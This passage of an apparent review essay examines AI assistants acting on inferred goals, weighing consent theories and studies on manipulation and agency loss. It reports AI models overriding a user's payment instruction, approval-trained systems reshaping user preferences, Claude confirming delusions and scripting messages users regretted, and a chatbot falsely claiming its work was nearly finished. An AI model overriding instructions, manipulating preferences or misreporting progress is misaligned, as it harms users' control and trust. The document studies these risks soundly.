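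Adults seem to make a similar distinction. Mihale-Wilson (2025), in *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS*, studied how 305 people responded to different levels of initiative by AI assistants across 23 everyday scenarios. They broadly accepted what she calls soft paternalism but consistently resisted fully autonomous action. This doesn't show that people endorse Feinberg's rule, because her term seems to refer to a milder degree of intervention, while Feinberg's soft paternalism depends on whether the person's choice is voluntary.

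In *From Whether to How Much* (2025), she also asked 272 people how much they would delegate in 23 everyday scenarios. They most often chose to delegate part of the task. For Ana, this might mean letting the assistant draft a schedule while she makes the payments. An offer would fit that preference better than silence or a transfer.

These results provide little guidance on how preferences change when more is at stake. Luo's players had a bonus of at most 3 dollars at stake in the whole session, and Pu's programmers were coding small, self-contained exercises. One developer who tried an early version of Kuo's assistant wanted smaller edits because accepting a large one felt too risky. That suggests people become more wary of finished acts as the possible damage grows, but they might also become more willing to hear a warning. Researchers could test both possibilities by offering the same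 help when a mistake would cost the user 4 euros and when it would cost 400.

### Interference that people don't notice

Mihale-Wilson found that people who resisted fully autonomous actions did not always consider them a threat to their autonomy. They might have objected for other reasons, such as a fear of errors, or they might not have recognised what they were giving up. This makes it risky to rely on users to object whenever an assistant goes too far.

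Reactance is the urge to resist when something threatens one's freedom. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit* describes an online experiment on whether people still react this way when an AI restricts their choices. The researchers asked 137 people to buy a T-shirt from a web shop under one of five conditions. A budget app either had no influence, nudged them, imposed a restriction they could reverse, imposed one they couldn't reverse, or restricted them covertly.

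Participants gave their reactions immediately afterwards, then again after reading about AI-supported decisions and how these can be paternalistic. The researchers found evidence of a "reactance deficit", meaning that people may struggle to muster their usual resistance against highly paternalistic systems. The reading could have prompted some participants to find fault the second time, and the choice concerned an imaginary T-shirt, which few people would care much about. Even so, the experiment suggests that a lack of complaints is weak evidence that an assistant has left people free to choose.

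In Li's survey, pupils who found the idea of proactive help annoying were less likely to accept a tutor that watched their work. Their views about preserving autonomy had no clear association with acceptance once the researchers accounted for their other ratings. Li and colleagues suggest that annoyance may include some of the pupils' concern about autonomy, but annoyance and loss of control don't always occur together. A warning before every payment would annoy Ana but leave her in control, whereas silently changing a payee would take away some of her control without annoying her, at least until she noticed. A company that judged its assistant by complaints would have reason to prefer the silent change.

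Counting how often people accept help doesn't solve this. Kuo's figures show whether developers opened a suggestion, which they may have done only out of curiosity. In Pu's experiment, participants didn't engage with 35% of the unprompted interventions, including those they never noticed, so their silence can't count as permission. Ana's failure to undo a new default can't either. Even a "yes" isn't valid consent if the person misunderstood the offer.

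A better experiment would test people's understanding as well as their satisfaction. After Ana had used the assistant for a while, researchers could close the app and ask her which loan received this month's 250 euros, who chose it, and how she could have stopped the payment. They would learn more about her control from her answers than from a high rating for helpfulness.

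## Can later or imagined approval stand in for consent?

Suppose Ana tells the assistant to put this month's 250 euros towards her small loan, but it pays the large one without asking her. Its developer might say she would have agreed if she had known the interest rates, which appeals to hypothetical consent. If she thanked the assistant a month later, the developer might appeal to subsequent consent. If she had told it in January to stop her from choosing the small loan, the developer might appeal to prior consent. All three defences appeal to Ana's will, so they look more respectful than saying the assistant knew best.

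### What Ana would have agreed to

Contractualists justify a rule by arguing that people would agree to it if they had suitable knowledge and motives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a seat belt law, which people might agree to if they know that they give too little weight to future benefits. People who know that they mix up figures might similarly agree to let assistants correct their payments. But such an argument shows only what reasonable people in general would accept, and Ana may have reasons that most people don't.

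In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, Enoch (2017) considers an unconscious patient who needs a blood transfusion, which doctors normally can't give without consent. It seems to matter that she would have said yes, but there are two reasons to doubt this. First, consent that nobody gave seems as useless as water that a thirsty person would have had in other circumstances. Second, if she would have agreed because she wants to live, that wish may justify the transfusion by itself, in which case her imagined agreement adds nothing.

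Enoch answers the second doubt by noting that the patient might have agreed out of fear of death, duty to her family or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. The doctor doesn't need to know which, so the fact that she would have agreed can still matter. This reply is strongest when we imagine her awake or better informed, and weaker when we imagine her more rational, because then we are probably asking what she has reason to do. An assistant may therefore ask what Ana would choose if she knew both rates. But if it asks what a more financially sensible Ana would choose, the answer will mostly reflect what its designers consider sensible.

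The reason for a person's refusal matters too. Enoch compares two unconscious patients who would both have refused a transfusion if awake, one because she is a committed Christian Scientist and the other because he is afraid of needles. He thinks the doctor may treat the second patient but is unsure about the first. Her refusal comes from a commitment she endorses and sees as part of who she is, while the man may regard his fear as something to overcome. Giving her the transfusion would be an assault on her self in a way that treating him would not.

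Enoch concludes from such cases that consent protects both non-alienation and sovereignty. Non-alienation means that a person's life follows her own deep commitments. Sovereignty means that she has the final say over certain matters. His example of sovereignty is a daughter who won't pass her father the salt because she worries about his health. The father has no deep commitment to salt, but if he insists and she still refuses, she wrongs him, because the decision is his. Hypothetical consent can sometimes satisfy the concern for non-alienation but never the concern for sovereignty, because once the father has decided, it doesn't matter that he would have decided differently under other conditions.

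The rerouted payment fits Ana's commitments if she has mixed up the two rates and wants to save money, but goes against them if she is repaying her brother. Either way, the assistant has ignored her sovereignty, because she had said where the money should go and the assistant could have asked her. She might also be like the colleague in an example that Enoch takes from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil. The colleague would gladly lend you a book if you asked, but would resent your taking it without asking. So even if the assistant correctly predicts that Ana would say yes, that doesn't show she would be happy for it not to ask.

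### What her thanks can show

Parents often restrict children in ways the children appreciate only later. Dworkin suggested in 1972 that such paternalism is a kind of bet that the child will eventually see that the parents were right. He called this future-oriented consent, which concerns what the child "will come to welcome". Carter (1977), in *Justifying Paternalism*, extended the idea into a general theory based on actual consent. Van De Veer (1979), in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*, quotes her condition, which people can meet by consenting explicitly before or after the interference, or by being disposed to consent afterwards when asked or given a relevant piece of information.

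*A Defense of Subsequent Consent* (Chwang 2009) is probably the best defence of the idea. Chwang argues that being thankful for an act is different from consenting to it. Suppose a prankster throws your bag into a river, and you later learn that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled into it. You can be glad he did it and still ask him to pay for your ruined belongings. For Chwang, someone who consents to an act doesn't mind it, in the sense that she gives up any claim to compensation. She can take this attitude after the act as easily as before it, so he thinks consent can have moral force either way.

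Ana's thanks therefore don't show whether she has consented. She may be pleased about the money she saved and still want to hold the developer responsible for a transfer she never authorised. To find out, someone would have to ask her whether she minds that the assistant moved the money without her permission.

Even if Ana says in February that she doesn't mind, the assistant had to decide in January. One familiar objection to relying on later consent is that the person might be struck by lightning before she can approve, which would make the morality of the act depend on luck. Chwang replies that we can judge acts either by what actually happens or by what the agent could reasonably expect, and that the lightning makes no difference if we judge by expectation. But he accepts that, by this standard, the justified expectation of consent is what justifies the act, and the later consent strictly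 confers no power. The assistant therefore needs a good forecast in January, which Ana's thanks in February can't improve. With the starting probabilities used earlier, there is still a 38% chance after Ana's first payment that she has a private reason for paying the small loan, and so would probably mind.

Chwang argues that every objection to subsequent consent applies equally to prior consent. People see the past too favorably, but they see the future too favorably as well. Ana might thank the assistant in February and regret the transfer in October, when her brother needs his money, but people also change their minds repeatedly before an act. These replies are reasonable, but they leave out the fact that a person who hasn't yet consented can still say no. If the assistant asks Ana only after the transfer, she can forgive it or complain about it, but she can't stop it.

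Later disapproval still affects whether further interference is justified. According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, pulling a man back from an unsafe bridge was justified even if he later condemns it, as long as nobody knew he would object, but interfering again would be wrong. Later approval can similarly affect what happens next. If Ana says "do that again whenever I mix up the rates", she has given ordinary prior consent to the next correction.

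### Held to an earlier instruction

Homer's Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and ordered them to ignore him if he begged them to untie him. In a more modest example from Van De Veer, friends agree not to let each other drive drunk. The case for respecting such instructions is stronger than the case for relying on later or imagined approval, because the person actually gave the instructions. She used her sovereignty to limit her own later choices, and a helper who dropped the arrangement at the first complaint would make it worthless.

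Ana's instruction in January has this advantage. But in March she tells the assistant to pay the small loan, and she has just as much right to decide then. Chwang reports two proposals for deciding which of a person's decisions counts. Feinberg would go by the most voluntary decision, with the earlier one perhaps taking precedence in a tie. Dworkin suggested that earlier consent prevails if the person explicitly ruled out later dissent. Under Feinberg's test, the assistant would need evidence that Ana's judgment was worse in March than in January. Under Dworkin's, it would need to know whether she had said in January that a later change of mind shouldn't count.

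Neither proposal is obviously right. Chwang imagines a creature that likes its red hat but, during its only five minutes of full lucidity, decides that the hat is demeaning and forbids anyone to let it wear the hat again. He has no firm view about what its companions should do. A passage from Mill, quoted in Dworkin's 1972 essay *Paternalism*, gives a reason to be cautious about the earlier decision. Mill thought people were the best judges of their own interests mainly when they judged from experience, especially present experience, and much less so when they made an irrevocable decision about the distant future. His point applies to Ana because in January she hadn't yet watched her brother wait for his money.

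It helps to ask what the instruction was meant to guard against. Ulysses expected the song to overpower his judgment and could describe in advance exactly what that would look like. If Ana had said "don't let me pay my brother just because he has shouted at me", a payment order ten minutes after a shouting match would be the case she had in mind, while an order after a quiet month would more likely be a new decision.

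The assistant could honour the January instruction by waiting briefly and asking her a question, which Ben-Moshe's reasoning also allowed. Holding the 250 euros for three days would cost her about 13 cents in interest on the small loan. Sending the money to the large loan would interfere with her choice much more, unless she had asked for that too.

### When help changes the person who judges it

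So far we have assumed that Ana's values stay the same while the assistant acts. Suppose instead that for six months it congratulates her on every euro of interest she saves and never mentions her brother. By June she thinks family loans can wait and is delighted that it rerouted her money, which would have appalled her in January. Her approval is sincere, but the assistant helped to produce it.

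*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this problem mathematically. The standard model of a decision-making machine, a Markov decision process, has a set of situations, a set of actions, and a reward function that scores each action. In the paper's version, the reward function depends on the person's current "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the machine's actions can change that state.

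In the paper's simplest example, a system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts in a natural state. Showing him the content puts him in an influenced state, and doing nothing returns him to the natural one. He scores being shown the content at −100 in his natural state and +100 in his influenced state. The natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the influenced Bob wants it always to show them, even if he stops being one. If the system shows him the content three times in a row, the total score depends on which state's scores are used.

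| Whose standard applies | Total for three showings | What the system should do by this standard |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was before | −300 | Never show the content |
| Bob as he is afterwards | +300 | Always show it |
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | Always show it, if it plans at least three steps ahead |

Most readers will side with the natural Bob, but Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable. For example, the scores could be identical for piano lessons that a child dreaded at first and later loved. Choosing whose standard should count therefore requires a moral judgment, because the scores alone don't determine it.

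Always trusting the earlier self doesn't work either. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, and later gives up those beliefs by chance, a system that follows his earlier preferences will lead him back to them. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served this ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

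A system trained to win approval can influence the later self even more easily. In another of their examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If the developer trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than encouraging good habits. It then supports her eating fast food, and she ends up truly satisfied. Carroll and colleagues say that the usual method of training chatbots on people's ratings is similar, because people rate a reply after it may have influenced them. Ana's thanks are therefore better evidence if nobody trained the assistant to get them.

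Making the system more short-sighted removes some of these incentives but adds others. Influencing Bob benefits the system only from the third step, but a system that plans one step ahead may still choose clickbait because it doesn't account for the user's later loss of trust.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each one either allows influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that the system can hardly do anything. They use tiny examples and assume that the system already knows what every version of the person would want. A real assistant would have to estimate this, which would make the problem harder.

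### Advice and education change people too

A defender of helpful assistants can reply that this argument would also count against teachers, therapists and friends, who all change what people want. People often go to them for that reason. Carroll and colleagues agree that avoiding all influence would be a mistake. A therapy chatbot that kept to a client's initial preferences might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought simply because the client endorsed them at the start.

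Philosophers don't agree on how to tell acceptable influence from manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they dispute whether manipulation has to be intentional or hidden, and what it means to bypass someone's reason. Ordinary judgments don't settle the matter either. In a 2015 study by Fox and Tannenbaum, people's views on whether a nudge was manipulative varied with whether its direction suited their politics. Ana's opinion in June about whether the assistant manipulated her may likewise depend on how much she likes the result.

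Chwang proposes looking at how the approval came about. Brainwashed people may consent to what someone did to them, but their consent doesn't count because they didn't reach it through their own reasoning. By this test, Ana's approval is plausibly her own if she saw both rates and the dates of both repayments, thought about them and changed her mind. It is much less her own if she changed her mind after six months of congratulations that left out her brother. Chwang admits that he hasn't worked out which causes of approval are acceptable. Upbringing is a hard case because parents instil the values by which their children later judge them, and the children never had earlier views to compare.

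Another test is whether every self the person could become would rate a policy at least as highly as having the system do nothing. Carroll and colleagues call a policy that passes unambiguously desirable. Telling Ana the two rates would probably pass, because the Ana who wants to save money can use them and the Ana who wants to repay her brother loses nothing by reading them. Rerouting her payment fails, because the Ana who wants to repay her brother objects. For Bob, only doing nothing passes. The test is safe but demanding, since one possible self who disliked every message about money would be enough to stop the assistant from sending any. Its baseline is also the situation without the system, which may already be bad.

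Preferences can also adapt to circumstances without anyone steering them. In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, Enoch (2020) describes consent as both extremely important and often suspicious, and discusses adaptive preferences, which people form to suit the options they have. Once Ana's money has gone to the bank, she can more easily decide that her brother didn't need it. Something like this may have happened to the people in Yang's experiment who sent a softened letter and then said it was what they wanted.

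### Emergencies, small corrections and decisions that shape a life

Hypothetical consent is most useful in emergencies, where the person can't answer and waiting would do serious harm. If someone starts emptying Ana's account while she is under anaesthetic, the assistant may block her card because she would almost certainly want it to. Doing so conflicts less with her sovereignty because she has made no decision about it and can't make one now. The assistant should still check whether she has said anything that suggests she would object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that when a patient lacks the capacity to decide, authority can pass to an advance directive or a proxy. Similarly, an instruction Ana left before her operation should take priority over a guess about her wishes.

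For small acts that are easy to undo, a reasonable expectation that the person won't mind is often enough. Enoch mentions gently touching a sleeping train passenger to wake them at the last stop. Chwang consented afterwards when a student cited his unpublished draft and only then asked permission. Similarly, the assistant could correct a misspelt payment reference, provided it tells Ana and lets her change it back. Enoch also describes a composer who seems to have made a slip in her score. Correcting it may respect her authority over the music, but not if she is there insisting that the note is right. This reasoning doesn't cover Ana's rerouted payment, because she probably can't get the 250 euros back and the assistant has overruled an instruction.

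Later approval is least reliable for decisions that shape a person's life. Suppose Ana asks the assistant to send her application to a nursing course, and it secretly holds the application back because it predicts she will be happier in her present job. A year later she has been promoted and approves of what the assistant did. But if it had sent the application, she might by then have been a happy nursing student who approved of that instead. If she would approve of either outcome, her approval can't justify choosing one for her. Hypothetical consent has a similar weakness, because what she would agree to may depend on which life we imagine her already living.

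Prior consent is a somewhat better justification, but only within limits. Ana could ask the assistant to make her wait a week before she resigns from any job, since she would still make the decision herself. An instruction that took the decision away from her would be harder to defend while she could still make it. Even an advance directive is harder to rely on if the person can still express a wish. Chwang asks whether an explicit request that a man made when he was well really permits anyone to euthanise him once he is mildly senile and no longer wants to die.

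## Does help based on inference reduce people's agency over time?

Suppose Ana keeps her assistant for five years. It pays her bills, moves her savings and picks her insurance, usually before she asks. She might make fewer financial decisions. She might get worse at making them, and struggle to compare two loans if the assistant stopped working. Or her decisions might stop expressing what she cares about, for instance if she started putting interest savings ahead of her brother because the assistant always did.

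Each of these changes can happen without the others, though people often call all of them a loss of agency. Someone who hires an accountant makes fewer decisions and may be no worse off. Someone who can compare loans well may still follow a suggestion that conflicts with her values. That mainly affects her autonomy, since she may still be very effective at getting results.

### How satisfying intentions could shrink them

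Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023), in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, argue that an AI system could take control away from people simply by trying to do what they intend. They are mainly concerned with future systems far more capable than people. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People's intentions have outside causes. Upbringing, culture and other people shape what someone wants, and an AI system that advises them can shape it too.
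2. People can't reliably tell when they have lost control. They tend to feel in control when an action has the result they expected, even if something else influenced their choice.
3. A system that aims to satisfy intentions picks the action it expects people to approve of. Nothing in this aim counts the options they will have later.
4. Simple, predictable intentions are easier to satisfy than complicated ones.
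5. A capable system will therefore find that it can score well by making people's intentions simpler.
6. People end up with fewer goals and less control over their future, although the system never sought power or misunderstood what they wanted.

An assistant rewarded for Ana's satisfaction over several years would do better if she came to want fewer things. If she wants to save money, help her brother and retrain as a nurse, almost any plan will disappoint her in some way, whereas she could get what she wants from a loan calculator if she only wanted to pay as little interest as possible.

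Few people would dispute the first premise. The second has some support, but much of the evidence concerns simple actions, in which the brain compares the expected result with the actual one within about a second. This is weak evidence that Ana could fail to notice, over several years, that she has stopped caring about her brother. Mitelut and colleagues also accept that some drives, such as hunger, are very hard to change.

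Whether the third premise holds depends on what the developer rewards. In an assistance game, the robot's reward depends on what the person values, so the robot gains nothing by changing only what she asks for. A system that plans only its next reply also has no incentive to change her slowly, as Carroll's example of Bob showed. That incentive is strongest when a developer rewards a system for approval that comes much later.

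The fifth premise is the most doubtful, because Mitelut and colleagues claim that systems will necessarily end up simplifying people's intentions. A company that sells financial services might earn more if Ana had more goals. Its assistant would then have a reason to give her new wants, which could also threaten her autonomy but would not simplify her intentions.

They illustrate the argument with simulations in which a person repeatedly chooses among four actions that are equally good on average. When only random influences changed how much the person valued each action, the person chose all four at similar rates over 10,000 choices. The researchers then added a system that recommended the action it rated highest and slightly raised the person's valuation of that action. Each nudge was only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but the person came to choose a single action almost all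 the time. The nudges accumulated because they kept favouring the same action, while the random influences partly cancelled out.

The favourite action may have been no better than the others. In a simpler simulation, the system only observed the person. It rated one action as best 31% of the time and another 18% of the time, although both were worth the same in the long run.

The simulations show that a small, consistent push can have a large effect, but the researchers assumed that a recommendation makes people value an action more. The simulated person also collected more reward with the system than without it, so anyone who sees the effect as a loss must value the other options for their own sake or expect the person to need them later.

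As a remedy, Mitelut and colleagues propose adding a separate term to the system's objective that rewards keeping people's goals within reach and penalises the loss of any goal. This resembles the empowerment objectives of the fourth position, except that it counts only goals that promote well-being. They also think AI systems will increasingly have to judge the effects on agency, because people won't be able to foresee them. Relying on the system's judgement could lead to the paternalism it is meant to prevent, for instance if an assistant refused to lock Ana's standing order when she asked. They admit that a full calculation may be intractable, and suggest starting with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Checking against that list could rule out serious abuses, but would be little help in deciding the order of Ana's repayments.

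### What people hand over to Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude on Anthropic's consumer service between 12 and 19 December 2025. One Claude model filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest. Its ratings were within one severity level of a human's more than 95% of the time.

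The researchers define an interaction as disempowering to the extent that it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgments less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. They could rarely tell from a transcript what someone's values were, so they measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation has one of these effects. Anthropic gives approximate rates for each kind.

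| Kind of potential | What a severe case looks like | Severe | Moderate | Mild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 60 |
| Value judgment distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgments to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 70 |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions in several areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 47 |

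Severe cases are rare, but at a rate of about 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did roughly 5% of those about health and 5% of those about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations, and Anthropic puts it at about 1.2% for business and finance. Ana would therefore run little risk by asking which loan costs more, but more risk by asking whether her brother is taking advantage of her.

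In the worst conversations about relationships, Claude called partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. In others, it agreed with users who believed that family members or government agencies were conspiring against them. In the most common form of action distortion, Claude wrote a complete script, such as a message to a romantic interest that the user apparently sent word for word.

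Users generally asked for these judgments and scripts. Anthropic concludes that the problem arises when people voluntarily give up their judgment and Claude goes along without steering them. This differs from an assistant guessing Ana's goal and reordering her payments before she has asked for anything.

### High ratings and later regret

*Who's in Charge?* analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over this period, most sharply around June 2025. Users discussed risky topics more often, but the share also rose within those topics, so the change in topics doesn't explain the whole increase. The paper doesn't identify the cause. Users may have become more willing to discuss their problems, or different people may have been giving ratings. Better models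 may also have drawn fewer complaints about ordinary failures, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the feedback.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of all three kinds. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that users had actually made a judgment or acted in a way that conflicted with their values. In one group of about 50 cases, Claude had drafted or coached messages that people then sent to romantic interests, former partners or relatives. Many soon regretted it. "It wasn't me," one wrote, and another wished they had listened to their own intuition.

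People who had adopted false beliefs and apparently acted on them still rated the conversations favourably, and most kept those beliefs. So regret can reveal some harm, but people who are still deceived have no reason to feel regret.

High ratings could also influence training. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores replies so that developers can train an assistant to produce better ones. They had Claude Opus 4.5 generate 3,600 candidate conversations, kept the 360 most likely to draw out disempowering replies, and used the preference model to choose among up to 32 replies to each. Choosing from more replies did not much change the share of disempowering ones. This is some evidence against the claim that systems trained to win approval will necessarily reduce people's agency. But the test covered individual replies, so it couldn't detect an assistant that changed someone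 gradually over months.

The main study has similar limits. It measured potential, and most advice from an expert carries some potential to mislead. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they would miss a user who regretted a message a week later and never told Claude. They also had no comparison group, so the study can't show that Claude caused these problems or how common they are with other assistants. Someone who gets a script from Claude might otherwise have got a worse one from a friend, and someone who believes in a conspiracy may have believed in it before the conversation. Two of the study's four authors worked at Anthropic.

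### When the help is withdrawn

Experiments can show more about causes because researchers can randomly assign some people to work without AI. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) report three such experiments with 1,222 people in total, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension.

In the first, one group worked through 12 fraction problems with help from GPT-5 and another worked through them without it. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so anyone using it could get the answer by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. On average, people who had used the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%. The other group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

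These figures probably exaggerate the effect, because the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and the assistant helped weak participants pass that test. They excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone on three easy problems beforehand. The control group also had a sidebar with worked answers to those problems, which disappeared at the same point as the assistant. People who had been given access to AI solved 71% of the final problems, compared with 77% for the control group, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.019). They skipped 10%, compared with 7%, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.24).

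The results varied with how people said they had used the assistant.

| Group | People | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI during practice | 277 | 77% | 7% |
| AI, mainly for answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| AI, for hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| AI available but not used | 37 | 89% | 7% |

Those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. But participants chose for themselves whether to ask for hints or answers, so those who chose hints may have been more interested in learning. The groups had done similarly well on the first three problems, but a test that short and easy would miss many differences between them.

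Liu and colleagues suggest that the assistant teaches people to expect immediate answers, so they give up sooner. But people who copied answers also missed the practice, which could explain much of the drop even if their persistence didn't change. Participants' pay didn't depend on their answers, and some may have lost interest when the assistant was taken away. The experiments lasted about 15 minutes, so they don't show whether the effect would last.

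*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial in which Bastani and colleagues found a similar pattern. About 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics, some with unrestricted access to GPT-4. Those students did 48% better during practice but 17% worse than the control group in an exam without AI. According to Liu and colleagues, a version of the tutor that guided students instead of simply answering partly reduced this harm.

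Together, these trials give fairly good evidence that getting answers from AI can weaken people's performance when they next work alone. But they test skills with right and wrong answers. Deciding whether to repay a brother before a bank takes a different kind of ability, and someone could get worse at fractions without getting worse at making such decisions.

### When losing a skill matters

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues count a lost skill as disempowering only when the person needs it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values, or act on those values. Their example of a loss that doesn't count is someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS.

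By that standard, Ana loses little if she forgets how to calculate compound interest but can still use a reliable calculator. She loses much more if she can no longer recognise that repaying her brother is a reason to accept a higher cost. The skills she needs to check the assistant fall between these. If she can't tell a good estimate of interest from a bad one, she may still make her own decisions, but base them on wrong figures.

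The philosophical idea of scaffolded autonomy supports this more relaxed view of dependence. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, reject the traditional emphasis on patients deciding independently. People routinely make autonomous decisions with help from other people, maps and calculators. A language model could likewise explain medical information to a patient and help her clarify her values and decide in ways that fit her culture.

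On this view, testing someone without their assistant is a bit like testing their eyesight without their glasses. It measures something about the person, but not how well they manage in ordinary life. If the assistant is accurate and always available, the test may have little bearing on whether Ana can run her finances.

But the company can withdraw the assistant, change how it works or raise its price. Unlike glasses, an assistant can also influence which options Ana considers and how she weighs them. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that language models raise problems about who is responsible for what a patient believes and whether her choice is authentic. They want developers to address these problems in their designs.

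They also use "scaffolding" differently from many teachers, who use it to mean temporary help that a learner gradually stops needing. Liu and colleagues want assistants to build this kind of long-term competence. Ana could reasonably prefer permanent help with arithmetic and temporary help with planning a budget, but an assistant can't tell which she wants just from seeing her struggle.

### People who feel more capable

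Many regular users believe AI has given them more agency. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore who used chatbots every day. They collected video diaries in 2025, interviewed people at home or at work for about two hours each, and later spoke to 12 of them again.

People most often felt more able to shape their own lives. Some finished tasks faster or thought more clearly, while others understood their emotions better or dealt better with people. A parent in Singapore learned enough about autism services to judge whether clinicians were worth paying, and no longer felt out of control. A flight attendant in Germany learned to work as a DJ. Fewer people felt more able to influence institutions, and many felt powerless over what AI would do to society.

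People often kept using chatbots after serious errors. One business owner asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors. It repeatedly told her the work was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before the meeting. She wrote the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, which she credited with helping her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a cult.

These accounts cover months of ordinary life, which a short experiment on fractions can't do, and some of the benefits were concrete. But Beacock and colleagues relied mainly on self-reports and couldn't establish that AI caused the changes. They recruited daily users, so they would have missed anyone who had given up on chatbots because they felt less capable. Google funded the research and employed several of the researchers.

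A believer in the depletion argument could reply that people would feel this way even if they were losing control, because the second premise allows the feeling of control to differ from actual control. That is possible, but it doesn't show that anyone has lost control. If feeling powerful and feeling powerless were both signs of loss, no user's report could ever be evidence against the theory. Showing a loss of control would require an independent measure, such as what people can still do or whether their choices match values they stated earlier.

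Several participants suspected that their gains from AI came with losses. An American who used AI to analyse data was about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum when he told himself to do it in his head because he was "getting dumb". AI could have improved his work while making him less mentally agile.

The people who reported the largest gains tended to have unstable lives and little support. One woman who had lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends called her chatbot her adviser and "big sister". Sharma and colleagues found that disempowerment potential was higher for more vulnerable users. The people who get the most from an assistant may therefore also be the easiest for it to lead astray, so we can't tell from their gratitude or their vulnerability whether it has helped them.

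### If nobody asked for the help

Very little of this evidence isolates help based on inference. Claude's users mostly asked for advice, Liu and colleagues gave people an assistant they could consult, and the people Beacock's team interviewed had chosen to use chatbots daily. Any conclusion about assistants that act on a guess is therefore an extrapolation from these findings.

This is easiest to do for the number of decisions people make. None of these studies counted people's decisions before and after they started using AI, but 61% of those with the assistant in the second fractions experiment said they used it mainly to get answers. An assistant that acts before Ana asks would probably leave her with even fewer decisions, since she might never consider the question. That needn't be a loss. One participant in Singapore said AI had freed her to take two-hour lunches with colleagues, which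 she preferred to rushing back to work. Ana might be equally happy never to think about her phone bill again. But if the assistant also decided which lender she repaid first, she might not realise she had a choice between her money and her brother.

The withdrawal trials are relevant to people's ability to decide, but they leave the effect of timing unclear. Inferred help could do more damage than requested help because it can arrive before someone has tried to solve the problem. It could also do less damage if the assistant recognised that Ana was stuck and offered a small hint instead of an answer. Researchers would need to compare requested and unrequested versions of the same help, then withdraw both.

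Some evidence also suggests that AI can change what people's decisions express. *Who's in Charge?* cites Jakesch and colleagues (2023), who found that writing with an opinionated language model shifted the opinions in the finished text. It also cites Cheng and colleagues (2025), who found that people were less willing to repair a real conflict after talking to a sycophantic AI. Neither finding depends on the AI inferring a goal and acting on it unasked.

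An assistant's wrong guess about what a user values may also gradually become true. Suppose Ana pays the small loan first only because she has mixed up the interest rates. The assistant concludes that family loyalty matters most to her and starts reminding her how much her brother must appreciate the money. After a year, she might really put him first. Her payments would then confirm the assistant's guess, even though it was wrong when the assistant made it. HumanAgencyBench scores single replies, so it would not detect such a slow change.

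Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants periodically check in with their users, as people do with one another. Ana's assistant could show her the goal it has inferred and what it has done because of it, then ask whether the goal is hers. It should do this early, since after a year of reminders she might say yes to a goal that began as the assistant's mistake. It should also keep her first answers where she can read them, so she can judge for herself whether and why she has changed her mind.
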